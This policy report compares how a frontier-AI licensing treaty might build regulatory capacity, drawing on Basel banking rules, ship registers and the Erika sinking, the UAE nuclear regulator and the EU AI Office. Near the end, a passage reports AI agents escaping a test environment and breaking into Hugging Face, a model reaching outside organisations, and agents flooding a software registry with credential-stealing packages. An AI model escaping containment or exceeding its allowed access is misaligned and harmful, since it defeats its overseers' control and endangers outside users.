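Kenya could leave out the advanced parts of Basel because it was under no obligation to adopt them, but a party to a licensing treaty would not have that freedom. If the treaty required every state to be able to test models, a country without testers would be in breach even if nobody had ever tried to train a frontier model there. The banking record suggests that many governments would respond by publishing the rule and hoping nobody applied for a licence.

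The treaty could avoid this by tying each duty to what a state hosts. A state with no data centre and no licence applicants would then comply fully without inspectors or testers.

These duties should depend on how dangerous the project is rather than the size of the country's AI industry. When a small country supervises its banks badly, its own depositors and taxpayers usually bear most of the loss. But a dangerous model trained there could harm people anywhere, so a poor state with one very large data centre would need inspection as thorough as a rich state's, and probably foreign money to pay for it.

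Bank supervisors can usually compare one bank with another and check predictions against thousands of loans. Because so few firms develop frontier AI, a regulator outside the main developer countries might see one application in five years and have nothing at home to compare it with. It would need to see how other regulators had judged similar models, including the applications they refused. Bank regulators already cooperate across borders to supervise international banks, and common standards make this easier. An AI treaty could require regulators to share licence reviews, with protection for trade secrets.

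Regulators have less leverage over a foreign-owned firm. A developer that rents computing can move its next training run to another country, whereas a bank with local branches and depositors has a lot to lose if the host country withdraws its licence. The host could do as bank regulators do and require a local company to hold the licence, with staff who can stop the training and enough money to pay a fine. That company might still have no access to the parent's test results, so the treaty would also have to oblige the developer's home state to obtain them.

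Common criteria would give developers less reason to move, provided other parties enforced them. The motives behind Basel adoption matter most here, because if access to chips and markets depended on having the right law, governments would have good reason to pass one and little reason to pay for inspectors. Chip-exporting states could instead ask for inspection records and evidence that the regulator has refused or suspended a licence after finding a fault.

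## Ship registers that delegate inspection to private companies

Like the Chicago Convention on civil aviation, shipping treaties make each state responsible for licensing its own industry, but private companies often do the technical work. Every merchant ship flies the flag of the country that registered it. That country, called the flag state, must have the ship surveyed, certify that it meets international safety and pollution rules, and act if it stops meeting them.

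Some of the largest ship registers belong to small countries. According to UNCTAD's *Maritime and other transport* (2026), the world fleet could carry about 2.5 billion tonnes at the start of 2026. Ships registered in Liberia accounted for 447 million tonnes of that capacity, those in Panama for 350 million and those in the Marshall Islands for 318 million, together about 45 percent. All three countries run open registers, which accept foreign-owned ships. Greek, Chinese and Japanese companies own the largest fleets.

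The Marshall Islands has fewer than 50,000 people, and many of its ships never go there. A state like this cannot send officials to every port where one of its ships needs an inspection, so it relies on classification societies, private bodies that inspect ships for a fee and write technical rules for them.

### From treaty duty to certificate

The treaties let a flag state authorize a "recognized organization", usually a classification society, to survey ships and issue certificates in the state's name. Virtually all maritime administrations delegate at least some of this work, according to TRACECA, a transport programme linking Europe, the Caucasus and Central Asia. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, sets the terms in its *Code for Recognized Organizations (RO Code)* (2013), which took effect in 2015.

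Before a state delegates inspections to a classification society, it must confirm that the society has the technical, managerial and research capacity for the job. An accredited outside body must also certify the society's quality controls. Surveyors need either at least two years of technical higher education or a nautical qualification and experience as a ship's officer.

The state and the society then sign an agreement, for which IMO's *Draft revised model agreement for the authorization of recognized organizations* (2022) offers a template. The agreement specifies which types of ship, treaties and tasks the society will handle, including whether the society may withdraw a certificate or only advise the state to do so. It also covers liability and gives the state access to the society's files on the state's ships. The state sends IMO a list of the societies it has authorized and what each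 may do, and must tell the societies how to act when they find a ship unfit to sail.

After that, the state still has to check the society's work. The code advises the state to employ people who know both the state's rules and the society's, to read survey reports and to inspect some ships itself. The society should report at once any defect serious enough to keep a ship in port. This part of the code is only guidance. A state must verify that its societies meet the code, but the code sets no binding minimum for how many ships the state's inspectors must examine.

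States that use the same classification society can supervise it together under a written agreement. Several small registers could therefore share one audit team, as long as it checked compliance with each state's requirements as closely as that state's own team would.

IMO in turn audits the flag state, and these audits have been compulsory since 2016. Auditors use a separate code on how states carry out the shipping treaties. IMO's *2025 Non-Exhaustive List of Obligations* (2025) lists the duties, with an annex for flag states. IMO does not publish a percentage score for each country as ICAO does, so outsiders judge a flag mostly by what inspectors find on its ships in foreign ports.

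### The owner chooses and pays

The shipowner normally picks a classification society from those the flag state has authorized and pays for the surveys. If the society demands expensive repairs, it may lose the client to a more lenient competitor. Owners can also change flags, so a register that turns away old or badly kept ships loses the fees those ships would pay.

The IMO's code forbids a classification society to own, design or maintain the ships it certifies, or to depend substantially on one company for its revenue. The revenue rule protects a society from pressure by a single shipowner but does little about its dependence on shipowners in general. A society with 400 clients that each provide 0.25 percent of its income can easily afford to lose one, but a hundred might leave if it became known as the strictest in the business.

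Another rule covers owners who switch societies to escape a bad survey. Before the new society issues certificates to a ship that is changing society for safety reasons, it must let the flag state say whether the ship needs a full inspection. An owner can get around this fairly easily by saying that the reason for the switch is that the new society is cheaper.

Classification societies have some reason to be strict. Insurers and charterers rely on their judgement, and a society known for careless surveys is less useful to a responsible owner.

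### The Erika

On 12 December 1999 the oil tanker Erika, carrying 30,884 tonnes of heavy fuel oil, broke in two off Brittany. Rescuers saved all 26 crew members, but the oil fouled several hundred kilometres of coast. The ship was 24 years old and flew the Maltese flag. It had sailed under eight names and been classed by four classification societies.

Malta delegated the *Erika*'s certification to whichever classification society classed the ship. Bureau Veritas did so until June 1998, when the owner moved to the Italian society RINA just as the five-yearly survey fell due. The table draws on the *Report of the Enquiry into the Sinking of the Erika* by CPEM, a French government commission on accidents at sea.

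| Date | Who checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| February 1998 | RINA, before accepting the ship | Unacceptable without major repairs |
| June to August 1998 | RINA, five-yearly survey | Repairs, then RINA's highest class |
| May 1999 | Italian port inspectors | Looked only at certificates and found no faults |
| May 1999 | A service company, for Malta | The commission never received the report |
| August 1999 | RINA, audit of the ship's manager | Serious failings; RINA advised Malta to suspend the manager's safety certificate |
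| November 1999 | RINA, annual survey | Corrosion in the ballast tanks; new measurements due by the end of January 2000 |

RINA's first surveyor had found parts of the deck plating 18 to 68 percent thinner than when new. RINA accepted the ship after a yard in Montenegro replaced about 100 tonnes of steel. The commission thought that the owner and RINA had left too little time to prepare the survey and that about 7,000 thickness measurements were too few for a ship of that size. RINA's surveyor was also absent for some of the repairs.

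The hull began to fail in a ballast tank that few outsiders had seen. Neither port inspectors nor the oil companies that inspected the ship seven times in its last year examined its inner structure. The ship was usually loading or unloading when they came, which made the tanks hard to enter. The oil companies' inspectors mostly repeated what the ship's masters and earlier surveys had reported. Norwegian inspectors had asked for the ship to have priority for inspection, but a clean port inspection in May 1999 cancelled their request.

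Malta had a clear warning about the manager, an Italian company called Panship. After a port detained another of Panship's ships, Malta asked RINA to audit the company, and on 23 August 1999 RINA recommended suspending its certificate. Only Malta could suspend it, and Malta took no action. The commission believed that a suspension might have forced Panship to rework its procedures and changed what followed.

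Most of the Erika's seven sister ships had suffered structural problems. Several classification societies had classed these ships over the years but did not share information about them.

RINA maintained that it had substantially followed the rules and that owners and managers were responsible for upkeep, MarineLink reported. The French courts disagreed, and their experts concluded that RINA should have been able to detect the corrosion in 1999, according to ITIC's *Erika*, an insurer's account of the case. In September 2012 France's highest court upheld the criminal convictions of RINA, the oil company Total and the heads of the owning and managing companies, as summarised by CMI, an international association of maritime lawyers; Malta was not among those convicted.

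A treaty on oil pollution normally directs claims to the shipowner and protects others involved in running the ship. The court held that this protection covered RINA but that RINA had lost it by acting recklessly, according to IOPC Funds (2013), the intergovernmental funds that compensate spill victims. Claimants in the criminal case won €203.8 million, according to IOPC Funds (2019). RINA paid €35.8 million. ITIC puts the total damage at around €500 million. The final judgment came nearly thirteen years after the sinking.

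The American classification society ABS certified the Prestige, a tanker lost off Spain in 2002, on behalf of the Bahamas. ABS argued that, as the country's delegate, it shared its immunity from lawsuits. A French appeal court rejected the argument, and ABS's further appeal failed, according to CMI.

In response to the sinking of the Erika, the EU passed laws in 2001 that tightened port inspections and its controls on classification societies. Later laws sped up the retirement of single-hull tankers and created the European Maritime Safety Agency, which inspects the societies for the European Commission. Since 2009 the Commission has had to reassess each society it recognizes at least every two years, and it can fine a society or withdraw its recognition. An EU member with few ship engineers, such as Malta, which joined in 2004, therefore no longer has to judge these societies alone.

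### What port inspectors find

A port state can inspect a visiting ship and detain it until the owner repairs serious defects. Ratajczyk notes that the IMO, like ICAO, had trouble getting states to enforce its rules, and that regional cooperation came to be seen as part of the solution in both industries. Under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding (Paris MoU), maritime authorities in Europe and Canada coordinate their inspections and rank flag states by the results.

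Paris MoU's *White, Grey and Black List* covers every flag with at least 30 inspections over three years. The calculation takes a detention rate of 7 percent as normal and allows a margin for chance. A flag with N inspections makes the White List if its detentions do not exceed about:

0.07N − 0.5 − 1.645 × √(0.07 × 0.93 × N)

For Panama's 5,731 inspections, this gives a limit of 369 detentions, and Panama had 338. The table shows some of the latest results from the Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), with detention rates calculated from its figures.

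| Flag | Rank and list | Inspections, 2023–2025 | Detentions | Detention rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 3, White | 1,742 | 23 | 1.3 |
| Malta | 16, White | 3,637 | 101 | 2.8 |
| Marshall Islands | 21, White | 5,166 | 167 | 3.2 |
| United Kingdom | 24, White | 696 | 19 | 2.7 |
| Liberia | 29, White | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4 |
| Panama | 36, White | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9 |
| Comoros | 67, Black | 254 | 59 | 23.2 |
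| Cameroon | 69, Black | 138 | 44 | 31.9 |

Malta, whose delegation failed badly in 1999, now has about the same detention rate as the United Kingdom. Cameroon's rate is seven times Liberia's. Nearly every flag state delegates some surveys, so delegation alone can't explain a gap that large. But the ranking does not record how much each state delegates, so it cannot show whether states that do more of the surveys themselves do better.

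The lists also disadvantage small fleets. Morocco is on the Grey List after one detention in 43 inspections, a rate of 2.3 percent, while Panama is on the White List with more than twice that rate. With so few inspections, Morocco's low rate could be due to chance, so the formula rates its fleet as neither good nor bad.

A better objection is that port inspectors see only part of a ship. The Erika passed its last port inspections with a badly corroded ballast tank, and a register could rank well today even if its classification societies missed similar damage. The International Chamber of Shipping also rates the five largest open registers well, giving each no more than one of 19 possible bad marks, according to MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026). But the chamber represents shipowners, and its table partly reuses port inspection data, so it adds little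 independent evidence.

### Which checks seem to matter

Port inspectors work for neither the shipowner nor the flag state, and they can stop a ship from leaving. Their findings also affect future inspections. Hansa's *Port state control* explains that the Paris MoU ranks recognized organizations as well as flags, and that both rankings feed into each ship's risk profile. Ships with a higher risk profile are inspected more often. Delays cost money, so a careful owner has a reason to choose a well-run register and a respected classification society. This offsets some of the pressure on registers and societies to be lenient.

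Panama's recovery suggests that the flag state's own efforts matter too. Panama purged its register and returned to the White List after several years on the Grey List, according to The Maritime Executive's *Panama Ship Registry Returns to Paris MoU "White List"*. It screened new ships more strictly, improved its own inspections and singled out high-risk ships before they reached Paris MoU ports. The Maritime Executive's *Big Three* reports that Panama also lost about 5 percent of its tonnage over the period, though some ships may have left for other reasons.

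Nobody seems to have separated the effects of these measures. Panama introduced several together, and removing bad ships from a register improves its ranking even if those ships continue to sail under another flag. Still, Panama improved its record without giving up classification societies, though it had to be willing to refuse and remove ships.

### If private firms tested AI models

A state with no staff who can test models could authorize private evaluators to test them, much as Malta authorized RINA to inspect ships. If developers chose and paid the evaluators, an evaluator that reported a dangerous capability could lose its client. The regulator could instead choose the evaluator and pay it from a fee charged to the developer.

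This would matter more in AI than in shipping because there are so few developers. An evaluator with five equal clients would depend on each for 20 percent of its income, so it would struggle to meet the IMO's rule against relying on one company. A common fund under the treaty could pay evaluators instead, so that no developer could threaten their income. The treaty could also require developers to get the regulator's consent before changing evaluators, whatever the stated reason, and require that the new evaluator receive its predecessor's findings.

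The evaluator would need to examine the parts of a system that could hide a danger. An inspector who saw the Erika's deck and papers learned little about its ballast tanks. Evaluators who can only prompt a finished model, or who work inside a developer but see only what its staff show them, could miss a capability that better access would reveal. Evaluators who find a serious flaw should have to tell the evaluators of similar models. There was no such arrangement for the Erika's sister ships.

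Some of the state's work would take little technical skill. Malta did not need a naval architect to act on RINA's letter about Panship. A small AI regulator could likewise suspend a licence after a clear warning, if the law let it act quickly and its officials were willing to confront the developer. It would find a wrongly favourable report much harder to detect, so it would need a second opinion from someone the developer had not chosen.

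AI has no exact equivalent of a port, where foreign officials can hold a ship until it is safe. Countries where a developer sells its model could test it themselves and block sales if it failed, but this would come too late if the danger arose during training. Inspectors from other treaty parties could visit the data centre while training was under way.

A public ranking like the Paris list would also be hard to produce. A state that licensed two frontier models a year would have six results after three years, far short of the 30 inspections that the Paris MoU requires. The treaty body would have to test the evaluators directly, as it could test national regulators.

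The threat of lawsuits would probably do little to make evaluators more careful. RINA paid for only a small part of the Erika's damage, and an evaluation firm with a few dozen employees could cover even less of the harm from a frontier model. IMO's code notes that a flag state's law may require classification societies to carry liability insurance. An AI treaty could require the same of evaluators, but insurers would have almost no past losses to base their prices on.

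## The nuclear regulator the United Arab Emirates built with foreign staff

The United Arab Emirates had no nuclear industry in 2009. To regulate its first reactors, it hired experienced foreigners into a new national regulator, bought more help from technical firms, and relied partly on the South Korean regulator's assessment of the same reactor design. It also trained its own citizens to take over from the outside experts, whereas a small ship register can leave surveys to classification societies indefinitely. In February 2020 the Emirati regulator issued an operating licence for the first of four reactors at Barakah, on the Gulf coast.

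### Five licences in ten years

A federal law of 23 September 2009 created the Federal Authority for Nuclear Regulation (FANR) and gave it sole power to license nuclear activities. Its board appointed William Travers as director general, according to MEED's *Sheikh Khalifa bin Zayed issues nuclear decree* (2009). Travers had been an adviser at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets nuclear safety standards and reviews national regulators on request. In December 2009, the state-owned Emirates Nuclear Energy Corporation (ENEC) chose a group led by Korea Electric Power Corporation to build the power station.

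FANR licensed the project in steps. The dates below come from the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to the United Arab Emirates* (2011), World Nuclear News' *Construction under way at Barakah*, the news agency NucNet and the plant's operator, Nawah Energy Company (2020).

| Licence | Application | Licence granted |
|---|---|---|
| Select a site | 2 February 2010 | 28 February 2010 |
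| Prepare the site | 21 April 2010 | 8 July 2010 |
| Manufacture reactor parts | 21 April 2010 | 8 July 2010 |
| Build reactors 1 and 2 | 27 December 2010 | 17 July 2012 |
| Operate reactor 1 | March 2015 | 17 February 2020 |

The early licences required little of the new regulator. The site-selection licence, which few other countries require, did not involve judging whether the site was suitable. FANR could practise its procedures and recruit staff while ENEC was still writing the difficult application. An AI treaty could copy this order by having a new regulator license data centres before it judges any training plan.

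### Foreign experts and Emirati recruits

In September 2011 the Federal Authority for Nuclear Regulation (FANR) had 128 staff, including specialists of 22 nationalities. Emiratis made up 53 percent of the staff, but most of them held entry-level jobs and had science degrees but no relevant experience. FANR gave its Emirati recruits mentors and individual work plans.

FANR, ENEC and Khalifa University also ran an education programme for 166 students. Graduates had to work for the nuclear programme for five years and could choose the regulator or the operator on comparable terms. The IAEA praised this arrangement. The comparable terms removed the pay gap that causes aviation regulators to lose so many inspectors, at least at the start of a career.

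The later figures in the next table come from Emirates 24/7, TRENDS MENA's *Emiratis make up 74% of Federal Authority for Nuclear Regulation workforce*, Rasheed's *76% of UAE’s nuclear regulation workforce comprises Emiratis*, and Aletihad's *UAE met nuclear non-proliferation obligations, 78% of inspectors UAE nationals* (2026). The last column follows from the other two.

| Year | Staff | Emirati share (%) | Foreign staff, approximate |
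|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 128 | 53 | 60 |
| 2018 | 241 | 66 | 82 |
| 2022 | 248 | 74 | 64 |
| 2024 | 254 | 76 | 61 |
| 2026 | 245 | 79 | 51 |

FANR grew mainly by adding Emiratis alongside its foreign staff, so the rising share of Emiratis makes the handover look faster than it was. It had more foreign staff in 2018 than in 2011, and in 2024 it still had about as many as at the start. But Emiratis now do much of the core work. They make up 78 percent of the nuclear inspectors, and the team that reviewed the operating licence for the fourth reactor was 90 percent Emirati, according to World Nuclear News' *Fourth Barakah unit receives operating licence*.

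FANR's 2026 budget is 318 million dirhams, or about $87 million, according to the UAE Ministry of Finance's *UAE Federal Budget Yearbook* (2026). That is roughly what Britain spends on its AI Security Institute, though FANR also regulates radiation sources in hospitals and industry. Licence fees supply 295 million dirhams and the government adds 23 million.

Nearly all of the fee income probably comes from Barakah. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International reported that when FANR introduced fees in 2015, they ranged from 1,500 dirhams for a dental X-ray machine to 10,000 for a linear accelerator. Even at 10,000 dirhams each, the 1,770 or so licences FANR issued to medical and other facilities in 2025 would have brought in less than 18 million dirhams.

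FANR gets most of its income from one company, the operator of the Barakah nuclear plant. This is less dangerous than it would be for a classification society, because the operator cannot switch to a more lenient regulator. But FANR only began charging fees more than five years after its founding law, so the government had to pay to build it up. A poorer state would need foreign money during that period.

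### Reviewing a 9,000-page application

The Emirates Nuclear Energy Corporation's safety report for the first two reactors had 21 chapters and more than 9,000 pages. The regulator, FANR, had only about 30 technical reviewers in its nuclear safety department, so it bought half of the review work from three groups of technical support organisations. Several of these organisations did the same kind of work for regulators in the United States, Germany, France and Finland.

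The contracts covered about 18 person-years, which implies about 36 for the whole review, or 24 people working full time for the eighteen months it took. Nuclear Engineering International reported that 200 people took part, so most of them must have worked on it only part of the time.

FANR divided the application into seven packages. For each one, a FANR expert planned the work and a counterpart at a support organisation drafted the evaluation. FANR's staff then reviewed the draft, and its board made the final decision. The IAEA accepted this arrangement because FANR had enough expertise to check the work it was buying. A regulator with the same contracts but no senior experts of its own would have had to take the evaluations on trust.

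Much of the design did not need a completely new review. Barakah would copy Shin Kori 3 and 4, two South Korean reactors that the Korea Institute of Nuclear Safety (KINS) had already assessed. For about 60 percent of the sections in ENEC's report, FANR mainly checked the Korean findings and adopted them. It allowed this only where:

- ENEC's documents were complete enough to judge
- Korean requirements met Emirati ones
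- KINS had explained the technical basis of its review
- neither the design nor the operation of the plant differed from the Korean one in a way that significantly affected safety

FANR reviewed the remaining 40 percent independently. These sections covered matters such as new technology, major sources of risk, discoveries since the Korean approval and conditions specific to the Emirates. The Gulf is warmer than the seas around Korea, for example, so Barakah needed larger condensers and cooling-water channels. Its ventilation needed sand filters, and Emirati rules required thicker walls to withstand the impact of a large airliner. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, ENEC proposed extending the life of the backup batteries from 8 to 16 hours.

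Using the Korean assessment still took a lot of work. FANR sent 1,100 requests for information to KINS and either 1,600 or almost 2,000 to ENEC (two reports in Nuclear Engineering International differ). FANR also judged some of the reference plant's earthquake data for equipment to be insufficient, and promised to examine certain valves and shock absorbers during construction. It would probably have missed the insufficient data if it had just accepted the Korean approval.

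FANR granted the construction licence with some hard questions unresolved. ENEC's analysis of severe accidents lacked some information and had problems with validating its computer codes, and FANR left much of the instrumentation and control system for later review. This was defensible because a reactor without fuel cannot have a nuclear accident, and FANR could still refuse the operating licence. An AI model might become dangerous during training, so an AI regulator would be less able to postpone such questions.

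### The IAEA's staged approach and its reviews

The IAEA advises countries new to nuclear power to prepare in three phases, which it calls the Milestones approach. A government first studies what a nuclear programme would commit it to. It then passes the necessary laws and sets up the regulator and the future operator, so that it is ready to negotiate a contract for a plant. In the last phase it builds the plant and prepares to run it. The IAEA expects the process to take about 10 to 15 years. When a government asks, the agency sends a team to check progress on 19 subjects, including regulation, staffing and radioactive waste.

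The Emirates took just under twelve years from publishing its nuclear policy in April 2008 to licensing the first reactor. It did not follow the phases strictly. The second phase is supposed to prepare a country to choose a builder, but the IAEA reviewed that phase in January 2011, more than a year after ENEC had chosen one. The IAEA said this was its first such mission to a country that had just signed a contract for nuclear plants.

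In December 2011, thirteen experts from twelve countries spent ten days examining FANR. The team's leader said in an IAEA statement that the team was "impressed by the speed" with which the country had built its regulatory framework. In its report, the team also praised FANR's use of international standards, its early work on a management system and its willingness to act on outside reviews.

The team's criticisms were more useful. FANR had many vacancies, and the team called its high proportion of foreign staff a vulnerability. The team found no way for an applicant to appeal to a court or anyone else outside FANR. The government had not finished its policy on radioactive waste, and FANR had no explicit procedure for supervising the outside consultants who helped with inspections.

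The team noticed one case in which KINS appeared to be providing a service to ENEC, and warned FANR to watch for conflicts of interest. The mission may also have had a conflict, because one of the experts it assigned to FANR's licensing and review work came from KINS, whose assessment FANR was using. The report lists this affiliation, and there were twelve other experts.

IAEA reviewers returned in 2015 to check what FANR and the government had done about the recommendations (UAE Permanent Mission to the IAEA, *UAE hosts IAEA’s IRRS follow-up mission to review the progress in implementing*, 2015). Unlike ICAO's audits, these reviews are voluntary and produce no score. The 2011 report warns against comparing countries by the number of recommendations they receive.

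### Why the operating licence was late

ENEC had planned to start commercial operation in May 2017. World Nuclear News' *Barakah 1 receives generation licence* reported that ENEC formally completed the first reactor in March 2018, but the operating licence came almost two years later.

The operating company's lack of readiness seems to have been a main cause of the delay. An IAEA mission in 2018 found that the company still had to finalise its arrangements for running the plant. The mission counted FANR's request for a report on operational readiness as a good practice, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA completes UAE nuclear infrastructure review*. FANR's own review may have added to the delay. The operating application was 14,000 pages long, and FANR carried out more than 185 inspections and made about 2,000 requests for further information.

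Whatever the main cause of the delay, FANR did not license a major state project until almost three years after the target date. In 2011 its managers had assured the IAEA that they would put safety before the schedule. The delay is better evidence of FANR's independence than that assurance, but it would be stronger evidence if the operator had insisted it was ready and FANR had refused the license.

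Detailed enforcement rules have taken even longer. The 2009 law let FANR suspend or revoke a licence for serious violations, but in June 2026 FANR was still developing a regulation on corrective actions and fines, according to Gulf Today's *IAEA chief praises UAE nuclear safety and incident resilience* (2026).

### Whether an AI regulator could hire the same way

The Federal Authority for Nuclear Regulation (FANR) recruited from an industry that was more than fifty years old. Many countries had nuclear regulators, and an engineer who had spent a career at one of them could still assess the Barakah plant because its design descends from an American reactor that South Korea adopted in the 1980s. Few people have spent even ten years testing frontier AI models, and their knowledge goes out of date faster.

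The number of people required is also discouraging. If ten states each hired 60 foreigners, as many as FANR had in 2011, they would need 600 in total. Perhaps only a third would have to know how to test models, since a regulator also needs lawyers, inspectors and security engineers. Those 200 testers would still be about twice the technical staff of the British institute.

Hiring testers from the existing institutes would not increase the total number of testers. The developers are a better source, and a rich state might match their salaries. But a tester who had just left a developer could hardly judge its next application impartially, and there are so few developers that the regulator might have no other applications to assign. One or two rich states could probably staff a regulator this way, but dozens could not unless they first spent years training people, as the Emirates did while its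 foreign experts were doing the work.

Like Georgia in aviation, the Emirates has begun to help other countries. FANR recently reviewed Bangladesh's import and export controls as part of an IAEA initiative. An AI treaty could require the first states that receive help to lend staff to other states in return, which would gradually increase the number of staff available.

Reusing another regulator's assessment would work best for copies of an approved model. If a developer had a licence for a model in its home country and wanted to run it in a data centre abroad, the host's regulator could adopt the home regulator's tests and concentrate on the security of the site. It could treat many products built on the model similarly. A new frontier model, however, has no equivalent of a reference plant, and FANR's criteria always require an independent review of new technology that significantly affects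 safety. The host could still reuse an assessment of the developer's security practices or safety record.

FANR granted the construction licence less than three years after its founding law, so a new AI regulator might not need a decade before it can judge an application. Much of the time after the licence was granted went into building the plant. But the eighteen-month review would be too slow for AI developers, who may release several models in that time. FANR could also organise its work around one applicant and one reactor design, whereas an AI regulator with only one applicant might still have to assess a substantially different model each time.

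### Who oversees AI data centres in the Emirates

The Emirates also hosts large AI data centres, but it does not seem to have a counterpart to FANR for them. FANR's powers cover only nuclear and radiation safety, security and non-proliferation. The 2026 federal budget gives a telecommunications and digital government regulator 1.1 billion dirhams for digital and technical services and part of the space programme. The budget does not identify any authority that licenses AI development.

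A federal budget cannot show all of the UAE's regulatory capacity, because individual emirates have their own regulators. For instance, Abu Dhabi's environment agency had to approve the Barakah nuclear plant separately from FANR, the federal nuclear regulator. An emirate may therefore supervise the buildings, power supply or cyber security of its data centres. Those powers would not necessarily let officials examine a plan for training an AI model before work began, or stop a training run.

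If the Emirates joined a licensing treaty, it could probably recruit data-centre inspectors fairly quickly, since hardware and security engineers are much easier to find than model testers. It would have to rely on foreign institutes or firms to test models, probably for longer than its nuclear regulator, FANR, relied on its support organisations.

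## The EU AI Office as a single supervisor for 27 states

The European Union already has one supervisor for frontier AI models in all 27 member states. Under the EU AI Act of 2024, the European Commission's AI Office in Brussels supervises general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models that can perform a wide range of tasks. National authorities supervise most other AI. Member states such as Estonia and Malta therefore don't need to hire their own staff to test frontier models.

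The Act, however, lets a company train a model and sell it in Europe without a licence. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing the threshold for systemic risk, normally 10²⁵ training operations, and it then has extra duties. The AI Office can step in if the company neglects them. A shortage of reviewers would delay projects under a licensing system, but under the Act the models stay on sale.

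### Models, systems and who supervises them

The Act treats AI models and AI systems differently. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, a model is essentially a set of weights, and a system is a particular setup that uses a model. The Act's first draft covered only systems with a specific purpose, and legislators added the rules on models after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

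In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act and put more AI systems under the AI Office's supervision. The table shows how supervision has been divided since then.

| Type of AI | Supervisor |
|---|---|
| General-purpose AI models | AI Office |
| Systems built on such a model by the same company or group | AI Office, with exceptions |
| Systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine | AI Office |
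| Systems used by EU institutions | European Data Protection Supervisor |
| Most other systems, and most organisations that use AI | National authorities |

The exceptions leave national authorities in charge of AI used by police, border guards, courts and certain financial institutions, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*.

Suppose a Maltese firm builds a recruitment tool on a model it rents from OpenAI. The AI Office supervises OpenAI's model, and Malta supervises the tool and the employers who use it. If the tool rejects qualified applicants, Maltese officials have to work out whether the fault lies in the firm's software or in the model. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* states that they can demand the firm's documents, data and source code, but they need someone who can understand this material.

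National authorities can also ask the Office to act against a system that it alone supervises. The Office then has up to four months to say whether it will act.

### What the Office can do to a developer

The duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply, according to ECO News' *Portugal is not alone* (2025).

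All developers must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training material. Those whose models carry systemic risk must also evaluate the models, assess the risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice describes how to meet these requirements. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign.

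*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes enforcement powers that escalate in steps. The Office can start by demanding documents. If these don't settle the matter, or if its scientific panel warns of a systemic risk, the Office can evaluate the model itself, and the developer must give it access, which can include the source code. If the Office finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, it can order the developer to comply or to reduce the risk. In an extreme case, it can restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Office can also negotiate before giving an order, and the Commission can make any commitments the developer offers legally binding.

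The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €20 billion in turnover could therefore owe up to €600 million. The €15 million limit applies to companies with turnover below €500 million, so a start-up with €50 million could in principle owe 30 percent of its annual turnover.

A licensing regulator would need most of these powers after it had granted a licence. But the Office does not approve training plans, and its powers over models do not include entering a data centre to check how a developer trained a model. The 2026 amendments provide for on-site inspections, but only for the AI systems that the Office supervises.

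### The first four months of enforcement

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers. The Office also asked companies with systemic-risk models about their additional duties.

*EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that the requests went to more than 30 companies, but dates them to 1 September. According to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026), that was when the Commission confirmed them at a press briefing. Some of the questions were about safety, while others were about copyright and transparency and went especially to companies that had stayed out of voluntary talks with the Office.

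That summer, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the Office documents, but the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests about security, outside evaluation and monitoring, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reports that a Commission spokesman had already warned in September that the EU could recall models in extreme cases. No recall or fine seems to have followed by early December.

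Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. It applies to models that a company has placed on the EU market, and the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face incident was an internal one that OpenAI did not intend to release. Another model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, went on sale on 9 July while the incident was under way, which gives the Office a firmer basis for acting.

The duty to report serious incidents has a similar gap, because legislators defined "serious incident" for AI systems and never adapted the definition to models. It covers deaths and serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. A cyberattack that damages nothing physical may not qualify. The Commission says in its guidelines that serious cybersecurity breaches count, but the guidelines don't bind companies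 or courts.

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the Office, but not an incident in May in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned about the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

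A licensing treaty could avoid part of this problem by imposing its duties from the start of training instead of the first sale. It would still need to define reportable incidents to include attacks by a developer's own agents.

### About seventy enforcement staff

The Office had 145 staff in July 2026, according to a Commission official cited in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Only about half worked in the two units that enforce the Act, with 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. The European Commission's *European AI Office* lists four other units, covering subjects such as robotics, innovation and AI in health.

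Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told the European Parliament that most of the safety unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. That suggests the unit has between 20 and 40 technical staff. Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100.

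The Office's budget is hard to compare with the British institute's £66 million because the European Commission (2024) set up the Office within its digital department, under that department's annual plan. Euronews (2024) reported that the Commission did not expect any extra money for the Office from the EU's 2021–2027 budget. The 2026 amendments require the Commission to give the Office adequate money and enough permanent experts, but they do not set an amount.

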